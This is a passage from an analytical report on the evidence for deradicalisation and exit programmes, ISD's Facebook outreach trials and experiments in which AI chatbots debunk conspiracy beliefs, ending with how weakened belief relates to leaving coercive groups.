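The strictest of the main reviews is by Lewis and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. They counted a study as evidence of effectiveness only if it was an experiment or a strong approximation to one. They searched for work published since 2000 in seven languages and found 47 relevant studies, but all were about how programmes operate and none met that standard. Lewis and Marsden (2025), in *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, summarise the result by saying that robust impact evaluations are still missing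 and that the effectiveness of these methods "remains poorly understood". The reviewers also looked at research on gangs and other kinds of violence, which is further along, but reviews of mentoring and of intensive family therapy in those fields had mixed results.

*Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* covered work with people already involved in extremism ("tertiary" prevention) and had less strict criteria for including studies. From 11,836 search results up to 2019, the reviewers kept 17 studies. They concluded that efforts to change beliefs were harder to carry out, and on average less effective, than efforts to help people disengage and rejoin society. Education, job training and social activities did better than religious teaching or online challenges to extremist ideas. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 produced similar results.

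This finding agrees with Bjørgo's theory and with what Exit Sweden does, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The 17 studies include prisoners in Nigeria, former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and young offenders in northern England, and none randomly assigned people to theological teaching or job training. Programmes may also look better at job training than at changing beliefs because it is easier to verify that a client finished a course than that their beliefs changed. The reviewers warn that serious flaws in the studies limit confidence in their conclusions.

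There is only one usable result for children and teenagers. *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (December 2025), found 29 studies of work outside the criminal justice system, but only one measured effectiveness well enough to include. In that study (Kolbe, 2019), all the young people at risk attended a group programme, and some also got individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 82% lower for those with home support, but the margin of error runs from 10% to 96%, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias to be serious. Because both groups attended the programme, the study can't show whether the group sessions did any good. The reviewers add that a lack of studies doesn't show that programmes fail, or that prosecution would work better.

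A review from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, is more positive. Its reviewers screened more than 83,000 documents published after 2017, coded 95 reports and analysed the best 29 in full. They concluded that programmes "generally work", because most participants in most programmes reported or showed some benefit, and that relapse seems uncommon. They also noted that, with one notable exception, researchers rarely used comparison groups.

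The CREST and Campbell reviewers disagree more about what counts as working than about the evidence. People who enter a programme often do better afterwards, but the Campbell reviewers are right that nobody knows whether they do better than they would have without it. Heidi Maiberg, one of the CREST reviewers, concludes in her 2026 article that there isn't enough evidence to say which methods and programmes succeed.

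### Why the effect is hard to measure

Low relapse rates make it hard to tell whether a deradicalisation programme works. Suppose that 4 in 100 released extremists would return to violence without help, and that a programme halves this to 2 in 100. Among 200 people in the programme and 200 outside it, the expected numbers of relapses would be four and eight, a gap that chance alone often produces. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a study would need more than 1,100 people in each group, which is more than most programmes ever enrol. Relapse can also happen decades later, and counting it usually depends on the intelligence services. Daugherty cites a scholar who was suspicious of the low relapse rates reported by programmes in Germany, Mauritius and Saudi Arabia.

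Comparison groups also raise an ethical problem, because few officials would refuse help to someone who might be dangerous just to see what happens. Kolbe's design is one way round this, since everyone received some form of help.

People who volunteer for a programme differ from those who don't, so a high success rate among motivated volunteers might owe a lot to selection, as it might in exit counselling. Exit Sweden's staff regard a client's motivation as the most important factor in leaving, and they assess it before accepting anyone. Christensen also notes that most members of extreme groups leave at some point anyway. Making participation compulsory would remove some of the selection bias but might ruin clients' relationship with staff, and the Campbell reviewers could not tell whether voluntary or compulsory programmes do better.

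Programmes are also hard to evaluate because they protect their clients' names, as former comrades may want revenge. In Sweden, data protection law makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether Exit's clients stayed out. Channel publishes figures on how many people it takes on, but these are weak evidence of its effect. In November 2025 ministers told the UK Parliament that Prevent had helped almost 6,000 people turn away from radicalisation over about ten years. That count may include people who were not heading for violence. The Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026) explains that the scheme intervenes early and isn't limited to people who have already adopted an ideology. The Children's Commissioner for England reports that 71% of cases involving children had no clear ideology, so these children may have no group to leave or doctrine to give up.

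The mix of clients also changes. According to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*, Channel took on 18% of referrals in the year to September 2025, up from 11% the year before. If the extra cases are milder, the share of clients who do well will rise even if Channel is no more effective.

Practitioners don't agree on what success is either. Some of Maiberg's interviewees counted it as success when a client turned up and stayed, while others wanted the client to have a stable life and give up extremist thinking. When young clients left for Syria, one practitioner called it a failure, while another thought the parents had probably asked for help too late. About half of the 12 interviewees used no standard measure of their results.

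Maiberg would reserve "success" for clients who give up both the group and the ideology, and call disengagement alone "progress", because she thinks a threat of violence remains as long as the beliefs do. This seems too strict. Someone who has left a violent group for good and found work, but kept some ugly opinions, has escaped the group's control, which matters most for the question of coercive ties. Her definition would also require programmes to check what people think, and she admits that practitioners struggle to tell whether clients are lying about their beliefs.

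### Trust, tailoring and continuity

There is much better research on how programmes run than on whether they work. The Campbell reviewers found 28 studies of delivery, which suggest that programmes run better when they tailor help to the individual and have skilled staff who suit their clients and can win their trust. Good cooperation between agencies also helps. Political pressure, lack of money and a heavy focus on the client as a risk make delivery harder.

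All 12 of Maiberg's practitioners stressed trust. The CREST reviewers explain that it might matter because people who are disillusioned with a group still need a chance to leave safely and for good, and they have to trust whoever offers it. Often that is a relative or friend, as it was for the young people in Oslo. This is close to Stein's idea of a safe relationship outside the group. But most of the evidence comes from interviews with staff and clients, and trust could be partly a result of leaving, since a client who is already on the way out will find it easier to trust a coach.

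Continuity risks making clients dependent. The Campbell reviewers report that staff can be reluctant to close cases and that ending the relationship smoothly is difficult. Most programmes in Maiberg's sample never quite close a case, and call former clients once or twice a year to ask how they are. That is too little contact to make anyone dependent, but a person who starts to slip back knows whom to ring. During mentoring, a good mentor works towards not being needed. One exit worker tells clients that "our main goal is that you don't want to hang out with us".

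### Former members as mentors

Former extremists have an advantage as mentors because they know the group and show that people can leave it. Several of Exit's clients were ashamed of their past and felt that a coach with the same past could not condemn them. But a shared past can distort the work. Christensen argues that it helps mainly at the beginning, and only if the coach has reflected on it carefully and learned a method. In the 14-year-old's case it may have made things worse, because an insult from a former neo-Nazi is harder to dismiss than one from a social worker.

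Eight of the 29 studies in the CREST review dealt with former members of extremist groups. The review found plausible benefits to using them as mentors, but no clear evaluation of whether they get better results than other mentors. It did find that mentoring can strengthen former members' own break with extremism. That is a good reason to employ them, but it also gives them a personal stake in the relationship.

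Training also matters. Maiberg found that former extremists in small, new organisations often relied on intuition. One mentor takes neo-Nazis to synagogues like those they used to attack, with the congregation's agreement, to hear about the harm and apologise. Another orders DNA tests to show clients that their ancestry is mixed. Either might affect somebody deeply, but the mentor who arranges the synagogue visits had no rules for judging when the two sides were ready, or for protecting the congregation if a visit went wrong.

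### Strangers on Facebook

All of this takes a lot of staff time and reaches mainly people who have come forward or been reported. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, tried approaching people who had neither come forward nor been reported. Its two trials are the closest human precedent for a chatbot that tries to talk someone out of extremism.

*One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2016) describes a project in which ten former extremists were to write to people on Facebook who seemed drawn to violent groups. The team found 154 profiles but sent only 76 messages. More than 60% of the recipients saw the message, and 59% of those reacted, though "reacting" included blocking the sender or tightening privacy settings. One former extremist got replies from over 90% of the people they wrote to, and two got none.

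The second trial was larger, and Facebook paid for it. Davey, Birdwell and Skellett (2018), in *Counter Conversations*, report how the numbers shrank at each step:

| Step | People | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on pages that attract extremists | over 42,000 | |
| Picked out by software for violent or extremist language | about 7,000 | 17% |
| Checked by hand (a sample) | 1,600 | 23% |
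| Chosen for contact | 814 | 51% |
| Received a message | 569 | 70% |
| Replied | 112 | 20% |
| Exchanged five or more messages | 76 | 68% |
| Showed a sign of possible benefit | 8 | 11% |

One in five strangers replied, which is impressive for unsolicited messages. But only eight people, 1.4% of those contacted, showed signs of an effect, and the signs were modest. They asked to continue by phone or face to face, said the conversation had changed or challenged their views, or suggested that it had improved their behaviour online. Of those who hinted at a change of mind, two in five stopped posting extremist material on their own pages. That is a handful of people at most, and they may have continued in private.

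The trial had no control group, although ISD could have used the 245 people it selected but lacked the staff to contact. Comparing their later public posts with those of the 569 would have been an imperfect test, but much better than none. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the messages helped on balance. Davey and colleagues acknowledge that the messages may have hardened the views of some people who answered aggressively or blocked the sender.

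The staff were former extremists, survivors of attacks and professional counsellors. The former extremists were the most likely to get a first reply and the survivors had the longest conversations, but the counsellors, who had no such experience to describe, managed the most conversations. The staff member with the longest and most promising conversations opened by asking about the extremist material the recipient was sharing, then offered a mild, non-judgemental counterpoint. Vague small talk did badly. Speed also seemed to matter a lot. The staff member who replied fastest kept more than 80% of conversations going, one of them for over 500 exchanges, whereas slow answers tended to lose people. A chatbot can always answer at once, but the fastest staff member may simply have been the most committed, so speed may not explain the result.

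ISD's staff had to explain the project only if the other person asked. Seven people did, and all seven either ended the conversation or turned hostile. The researchers saw an advantage in talking online without labelling the conversation an intervention. By the test used in this report, that hides whose purpose the conversation serves, and it is less open than the exit counsellors' code requires. The seven cases don't show that honesty from the start would have failed. Anyone who asks a stranger "why are you writing to me?" is probably suspicious already, and learning the answer halfway through may feel like a betrayal. The trial didn't test a message that said at the outset who was writing and why. In the earlier trial, a recipient refused to engage with a sender who used a pseudonym: "I can't take anything you say because you could be anyone."

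Davey and colleagues did not expect online conversation alone to get many people out of extremism. They saw a request to talk by phone or in person as the most valuable sign, because it might lead to lasting help offline, and they recommended links with exit programmes. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) likewise describes most online interventions as good at finding people and starting conversations, but poor at maintaining the relationships people need to change their lives.

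## Can a conversation with AI weaken a conspiracy belief?

People who believe in a conspiracy theory often know more about it than anyone who argues with them. They may also believe it for quite different reasons, which a prepared rebuttal can fail to address. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo to hold debunking dialogues, in which an AI answers a person's own reasons for a false belief with evidence.

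These experiments used paid survey-takers and did not recruit from coercive groups. But some participants believed in hidden enemies and secret plots, and leaders of coercive groups also use such beliefs to keep members afraid.

### One dialogue, step by step

A reporter for the German broadcaster DW tried DebunkBot, a public version of the chatbot, while posing as someone who thinks NASA never sent people to the moon. The website prompted the reporter to describe the theory and then to say more about why it was convincing. The AI summarised the belief, and the reporter rated it 70 out of 100, or "probably true".

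In each experiment, the model restates the person's belief in one sentence, without judging it. The person rates that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The model then receives the sentence, the rating and the person's reasons, with instructions to persuade the person that the theory is wrong.

The model's reply depends on the person's reasons. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave may learn that it had a horizontal rod along the top edge. The model may add that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years. Another person may think the US government brought down the Twin Towers because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. Rand answered that argument in an interview carried by To Vima, saying that steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall, and that at 1,100 degrees it has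 already lost about half its strength.

The person answers, the model responds, and after three rounds the person rates the same sentence again. In 2024 the conversations averaged just over eight minutes. A randomly assigned control group chats with the AI about something unrelated, such as firefighters or whether cats make better pets than dogs. The researchers need this group because they keep only people whose first rating is 50 or above, and some of them would give a lower rating the second time anyway.

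### The 2024 experiments and their correction

The original paper found that the dialogue reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 conspiracy believers. Ratings fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first of its two experiments, and 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after 10 days and two months, their average rating had hardly changed since the dialogue. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

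Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the conversation hadn't discussed, fell by about three points. In the second experiment, people also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with others who believed it. Their intention to join a protest supporting the theory did not fall significantly, but few had intended to join one in the first place.

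In June 2026 the journal Science, which published the paper, warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan summarises the warning in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September they deposited a corrected version, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which includes 2,044 believers with complete ratings. The corrected data still show a reduction of about 20% that is present two months later. The separate figures given above for each experiment come from the uncorrected paper and may change slightly.

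These were bad mistakes for such a prominent study, but the finding no longer depends on that dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The original team has also repeated it with new participants and newer models.

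### Taking the dialogue apart

The first experiments could not show why the dialogue worked. The evidence may have persuaded people, but they may also have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, or warmed to a patient listener. The ratings themselves could have been misleading, because people wrote out their reasons just before giving their first rating.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults. The last column below gives the share of people starting above 50 who ended below 50.

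| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) | Moved from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| People know the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 | 19.5% |
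| Rated sentence leaves out the person's own evidence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| People rate the belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| AI must not use facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard dialogue in the first experiment. In that version, the model had to make clear that it considered the theory false without giving evidence, reasoning or alternative explanations, so it used stories, analogies and sympathy. A few people were still persuaded. One participant's belief in a government cover-up of UFOs fell from 85 to 10 after the model remarked that mysteries grow as people retell them, like childhood stories about hidden treasure. But most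 people's beliefs hardly changed. The first experiment had no control group. If its participants' beliefs would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as in the second experiment, the version without facts had only about a quarter of the standard dialogue's effect.

The researchers took away the model's sources and logic along with its facts, so nobody knows which of these matters most. Still, other evidence in *Just the Facts* suggests that they matter. When another model scored the AI's opening messages, those with more evidence and more cited sources were associated with larger falls in belief, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no difference. People whose belief fell mostly credited the facts and logic. Many of those who weren't persuaded complained that the AI hadn't given enough of either, and one wrote, "I wanted their sources."

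Exit programmes rely heavily on trust, so it is surprising that the model did just as well when it was instructed only to inform and dropped most of its friendly talk. But an exit coach wants a person to leave a violent group and build another life, which is a far bigger change than doubting a conspiracy theory about the moon. Rapport may be essential for that change even if it isn't needed to weaken a conspiracy belief.

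Facts produce the effect, which should reassure anyone worried about control. If an AI can persuade people without being liked, there is less reason to make them depend on it. A single message raises even less concern, because it kept an estimated 79% of the effect with no relationship. The margin of error is wide, from 58% to 101%, but even the low end is more than half.

Before the standard dialogue, participants read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental" and that the study was about how humans and AI discuss complicated topics. This hid the dialogue's purpose, because the model had been instructed to change their minds. Hiding the purpose is a fault by the five marks of control, so the most useful version in the table is the one that told participants the truth. It lowered belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard dialogue, a difference that could easily be due to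 chance. Telling people the purpose at the start seems to do much less harm than letting them find out halfway through, as happened in ISD's Facebook trial.

The size of any reduction in the effect is uncertain. Each comparison in the first experiment had only about 130 to 160 people in the altered version, so it could reliably detect a reduction only if the effect fell by at least half. Disclosure might not reduce the effect at all, or it might reduce it by as much as six points. No one tested an AI that both discloses its aim and sticks to informing, which is the combination a careful designer would probably choose.

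The table doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 is more persuasive than GPT-4, because the two experiments differed in other ways. The second balanced Democrats and Republicans and excluded people who said the AI had misstated their belief. An older version of GPT-4 had also produced a larger effect in the first 2024 experiment.

### What a fall from 80.5 to 65.9 means

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the average belief rating in the standard dialogue group fell from 80.5 to 65.9, a drop of 14.6 points, or 18%. Most of the drop was due to the dialogue, since the control group's rating fell by only 1.4 points. The average believer moved slightly less than half of the 30.5 points to "uncertain". They started a little above "probably true" and ended a little below it, still more inclined to believe the theory than not.

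An average fall of about 15 points could come from everyone dropping by 15, or from 25 people in 100 dropping by 58 and the other 75 not moving. The real results lie somewhere between the two. In the first experiment, ratings were much more spread out after the standard dialogue than before it. Of 1,058 people whose dialogue included facts and who explained their reaction to it, 474 did not lower their rating.

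The number of people who crossed the midpoint is easier to interpret. Of the 324 people in the standard dialogue who began above 50, 75 (23.1%) ended below it, compared with three of 197 (1.5%) in the control group. That is roughly one extra person crossing for every five conversations, a remarkable result for a few minutes of typing, given how long researchers thought such beliefs were almost immune to argument. Still, more than three-quarters did not cross. The count also ignores how far people moved, so a drop from 51 to 49 counts as a crossing but a drop from 100 to 55 doesn't.

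### Antisemitic conspiracy beliefs

One might expect antisemitic conspiracy beliefs to be harder to change with facts than doubts about the moon landings, which rarely shape anyone's life. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and tied to prejudice and political identity, and extremist groups use them to recruit.

In January 2025 Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published the report. The researchers asked 2,432 American adults about six theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events or that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable. The 1,224 who rated at least one above 50 went on to the experiment.

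Participants' reasons for their beliefs varied widely. Of the claims made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, the belief that a hidden group is replacing white Christians, 60% were each made by only one participant. A leaflet could not answer them all, but the model could respond to each person's own claims. When one participant claimed that Jews control the media, the model listed major media companies with non-Jewish owners.

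Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first had a debunking dialogue with the AI. The second talked with it about working from home. The third did the same, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The message gave no evidence and was meant to test whether people would lower their rating simply because they could now tell what the researchers thought.

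Belief fell 13.1 points further after the dialogue than after the chat about work, which is close to the 2024 results. It fell 9.3 points further than after the bare message, so being told off may explain about four of the 13 points, and the arguments explain the rest. The dialogue had less effect on people who believed the most antisemitic theories and on those who liked Jews least.

The conversation with AI did not make participants as a whole view Jews more favourably, but most had no strong dislike to begin with. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, ratings of Jews rose about seven points more than in the control group.

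The researchers contacted everyone again five to six weeks later, and 896 people (73%) replied. Average belief in the dialogue group, which had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight after it, was now 70.3. Four-fifths of the fall therefore remained, but part of that would have happened without any dialogue, because belief in the control group had also fallen by then. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect remained, using a method that compares each person's immediate change with their later one. In a simpler comparison, the groups still differed significantly in belief, but no longer in attitudes towards Jews.

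### Are paid survey-takers the wrong people?

All these participants had signed up to answer questions online for money. Such people are used to reading on a screen and following survey instructions. They were also more educated and less religious than Americans overall. An effect found in them might not appear in people more committed to their beliefs.

Some versions of this worry are not well supported. In *Just the Facts*, people enrolled without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, so believers who dislike debunkers had no reason to avoid it. Few left once they found out. In the second experiment, 5% of those in the standard dialogue dropped out after starting it, but assuming none of them changed their belief lowers the effect only from 13.2 to 12.5 points. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) also found an effect in a different pool of participants.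 It used Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive, to recruit Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election. Their belief fell after they talked with the AI, most of all among the strongest election deniers.

A belief's importance to a person seems to matter more than their certainty about it. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was only 5.8 points among people who gave their theory the highest importance rating. *Just the Facts* found a similar but weaker pattern, with 9.8 points for people who called their theory very important and 14.7 for the rest, though this gap could be due to chance. If the trend is real and continues, the effect would be even smaller for someone whose home, job and marriage depend on the belief. No data exist to check this. Costello and his co-authors say they don't know whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy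 groups.

Many believers may not start such a conversation unless they are paid. The 2024 paper calls it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers will choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. Even when ISD's human staff contacted strangers, most did not reply, although the staff did not begin by telling them they were wrong. The experiments measure the effect on people who do talk to the chatbot, and the effect on a whole population could be far smaller.

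### Do the ratings reflect real beliefs?

A participant who has just lost an argument might lower their belief rating to be polite, or because the researchers obviously want it lower. The bare message in the antisemitism study is the best test of this, and it produced less than a third of the effect. It may not capture all of the pressure, since a short message is easier to ignore than three rounds of personal argument. But politeness should also wear off, and participants who came back two months later were no longer talking to the AI.

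Another possibility is that people gave up one bad argument but kept the theory. The sentence they rated sometimes included their own evidence, so a believer could rate it lower after learning that a rod held out the flag and still think NASA faked the landings. *Just the Facts* tested this by leaving the evidence out of the sentence. Belief fell by 13.3 points, slightly more than in the standard version.

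Nobody has measured whether people behave differently afterwards. Participants said they were willing to unfollow accounts, but researchers did not look at what they then did online. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers dialogues about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. After the Kirk shooting, the dialogue raised trust in the official explanation but did not change support for political violence. That support was already so low, at about 12 points with or without the dialogue, that it had little room to fall, so this result is no more informative than the stated intentions.

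### Do people just defer to the AI?

If people believe whatever an AI tells them, a debunking dialogue replaces one authority with another. Several studies have looked for this. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk to the same kind of model but told some it was a human expert. They found no significant difference between the two labels. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate Dutch and German team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that chatbots reduce these beliefs even though people see them as AI.

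Trust in AI does help, though. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments and finds an effect of 10.7 points among people with low trust and 17.4 points among those with high trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had come to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. A coercive group could easily exploit this by telling members that all chatbots belong to the enemy.

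These results rule out a special reverence for machines, but not deference in general, since people also defer to experts. Almost nobody can check during an eight-minute chat whether the flag on the moon had a rod in it, so that fact persuades only people who assume the AI isn't making it up. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Penn State researchers found people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when it is badly wrong. The same sort of dialogue can also argue people into conspiracy theories, according to the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

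So a great deal depends on whether the AI's facts are true. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims from a sample of the 2024 study's conversations and found 127 true and one misleading. This is reassuring, but a selection of true facts can still be one-sided, and the model had instructions to argue one side.

The model was also supposed to talk people out of their theories whether or not the theories were true. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, an AI with web access judged about one in ten of the participants' theories to be plausible or mostly true. Arguing against a true belief could do real harm in a coercive group. In 1976, a member of the Unification Church who said that strangers were planning to kidnap members would have sounded paranoid but been right. An AI told to inform could say so. Since informing lowered belief as much as persuading did, there is little reason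 to tell an AI to persuade.

### How long the change lasts

*Just the Facts* measured belief only immediately after the conversation, so its results don't show whether the effect of any version lasts longer than another's. The effect of a single message might fade faster than that of a dialogue. The longest follow-up is still two months, in the first 2024 experiment, which found almost no decline. The antisemitism study found that about half the effect had gone after five or six weeks. The studies used different models, conspiracy theories and ways of estimating the remaining effect, so it isn't clear that antisemitic beliefs recover faster.

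Two months is long enough to show that the change is more than a passing mood, but it is short compared with the years people spend in coercive groups. The participants also went back to their ordinary lives, where most of them probably heard little about their theory, while a member of a coercive group would go back to people who repeat the group's beliefs every day.

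## Does a weaker belief loosen the tie to the group?

A Mormon woman told The Rooster, an American magazine, that she was terrified of losing her family if she left her church: "So I stay because I'm afraid, but I don't really believe anymore." In a debunking experiment, she would count as a complete success, although she is still a member. By contrast, Sue, a British woman raised as a Jehovah's Witness, said she was still "101% JW" when her church expelled her at 25. This happened a few days after her wedding, because the church did not recognise her husband's divorce. She was one of six former Witnesses interviewed for *Grieving the Living* (Ransom, Monk and Heim, 2021).

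Debunking studies measure how confident a person is in one claim. A coercive tie also consists of relatives inside the group, perhaps a home and an income, a sense of who one is, and fear of what happens to people who leave. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult's investment model, which she first tested on friendships and romantic relationships, puts these together:

commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments

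Satisfaction is how far the rewards of belonging, minus the drawbacks, exceed what the person expected. Investments are whatever a person would lose by leaving. *Turning away from terrorism* (Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, 2014) suggests applying the model to terrorist groups and counts friendships, years of effort and threats against people who leave as investments.

Suppose a member scores 4 for satisfaction, 1 for alternatives and 6 for investments, which gives a commitment of 9 (4 − 1 + 6). If a chatbot persuades her that the doctrine is false and her satisfaction drops to 0, her commitment is still 5. A sister who offers her a spare room might also lower it to 5, by raising her alternatives from 1 to 5, without mentioning doctrine. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the model predicts who leaves a coercive group. But a review of 52 studies of other commitments, with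 11,582 participants, found that the model's factors explained about two-thirds of the differences in commitment. It also found that commitment was strongly associated with who stayed and who left.

### Friends who agree

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* comes closest to testing social ties. Before the dialogue, Costello and colleagues asked believers whether people close to them had ever said they agreed with the theory. Believers answered on a slider from 0 ("No, none of them") to 100 ("Yes, all of them"). If like-minded friends protect a belief, the dialogue should have had less effect on people with high scores.

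Agreement among friends did not reliably reduce the effect on belief. Among the 229 people in the top quarter, who rated that agreement at 80 or more, belief still fell by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with 13 points for participants as a whole. The researchers' best estimate is that the effect shrinks by 6.5 points from one end of the slider to the other, but the margin of error runs from an effect 19 points smaller to one 6 points larger. Agreement among friends might therefore make no difference, or it might eliminate the effect. The researchers also chose this analysis after the experiment, so the result is exploratory.

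The question also fell far short of measuring membership of a coercive group. A man whose wife and friends have all said that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't act alone can score 100, even if none of them would stop speaking to him for changing his mind. In a coercive group, people agree with one another partly because the group punishes disagreement. Participants in the experiment faced no such punishment, since they gave their second rating minutes after the conversation, before any of their friends could react. The result therefore answers a fairly mild version of the worry that social networks protect beliefs, though Costello and colleagues think it answers the strongest version.

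Like the 2024 experiments, this one did not track what participants did afterwards. For members of a coercive group, useful measures would be calls to relatives outside the group, missed meetings, or requests for help from an exit programme.

### Why people leave

*Why they leave* (2017), by Altier, Horgan and two colleagues, analysed 87 autobiographies by former members of many kinds of terrorist organisation, published between 1912 and 2011. It divided the reasons for leaving into push factors, which are bad experiences inside the group, and pull factors, which are attractions outside it, such as a job, a marriage or an amnesty. Push factors came up more often, mainly disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, quarrels with leaders or other members, dissatisfaction with daily tasks, and burnout. Loss of faith in the ideology played a role in only 29% of decisions to leave, according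 to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*.

People who write memoirs are not typical members, and a writer who still loves the cause has a motive to blame the leaders. Altier and colleagues themselves warned in 2014 that former terrorists may use their accounts to pursue political goals or justify what they did. Still, a smaller study supports the same conclusion. *Suburban Bliss or Disillusionment* examined 27 people who left Islamic State and found that most left because they thought the group's violence was excessive and couldn't cope with its effects.

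In *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Disengagement and Deradicalization*, Jensen and Simi (2019) used court records, news reports and biographies to follow 300 American extremists who had left a group, given up crime or given up their beliefs. The table compares their results with those from the autobiographies and from the six former Witnesses.

| People studied | Loss of belief |
|---|---|
| Writers of 87 autobiographies (*Why they leave*) | Played a role in 29% of decisions to leave |
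| 300 American extremists (Jensen and Simi) | 34% left, gave up crime and gave up their beliefs, in whatever order; 40% left and gave up crime, but their beliefs are unknown; 22% gave up crime but kept the group, the beliefs or both |
| Six former Jehovah's Witnesses (Ransom and colleagues) | Three stopped believing before they left for the last time, and two only after expulsion; one left mainly because the group was too strict |

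None of this gives a rate for coercive groups in general. Even in Jensen and Simi's sample, anywhere from 46% to 100% of the people who left and gave up crime may have lost their beliefs, because public records contain so little about what people think. But the order of leaving and losing belief clearly varies, and some people leave with their beliefs intact.

Research on new religious movements is also divided on whether belief or ties weaken first. Altier and colleagues' 2014 review describes sociologists who think that ties usually break first, and that belief collapses once the people who made it seem plausible are gone. Other researchers found that disillusionment with a movement's ideology predicts voluntary departure. Belief can also last for years after membership ends. Free Zone Scientologists, whom the Open University article mentions, practise L. Ron Hubbard's techniques outside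 the Church of Scientology. Holden's *Cavorting with the Devil* found that former Jehovah's Witnesses often adopted a new religion but still saw modern secular society as soulless and hostile.

The contrast between belief and disillusionment is less sharp than it looks in these studies. Someone who decides that the leader is a hypocrite, or that the armed struggle is failing, has also changed a belief. But that belief is about the group, and debunking dialogues have mostly dealt with claims about the outside world. A chatbot could discuss a leader's conduct, but if the group is small, it may have no information about the leader. A former member who lived with the leader has a great advantage here.

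### How doubt can help

The best argument for weakening a belief is that doubt changes how other events affect a person. Jensen and Simi compared 25 far-right extremists who had left their groups with 25 who had stayed. Several of those who left named the birth of a child as a turning point, but it helped them leave only if they had already begun to question the movement. In people without doubts, a baby strengthened commitment, because they felt they now had to protect the child from ethnic integration. The sample is small and the cases were pieced together from news reports and court records, but the study included people who stayed, which most research on leaving does not.

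Doubt can take years to loosen someone's tie to a group. The sociologist Helen Rose Ebaugh interviewed 185 people who had given up a role, among them former clergy, spouses and convicts. In her account, people first doubt, then weigh alternatives, and finally reach a turning point, but some remain at the doubting stage for years. Altier and colleagues question whether the stages come in that order. One of Ransom's interviewees, Jo, became a Jehovah's Witness expecting Armageddon in 1975. She grew suspicious when it didn't come, and left 18 years later. A two-month follow-up in 1975 would have found that she believed less but was still loyal to the group.

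Some beliefs also keep members from leaving. A member who thinks that everyone outside the group will soon die has a strong reason to stay, whatever she thinks of the leaders. The Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups* summarises 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire, in which 81% of respondents reported fear-based teachings or apocalyptic beliefs. People with bad experiences were the most likely to respond, so the figure is weak evidence about groups in general, but it does suggest that such beliefs matter to many of those who were harmed.

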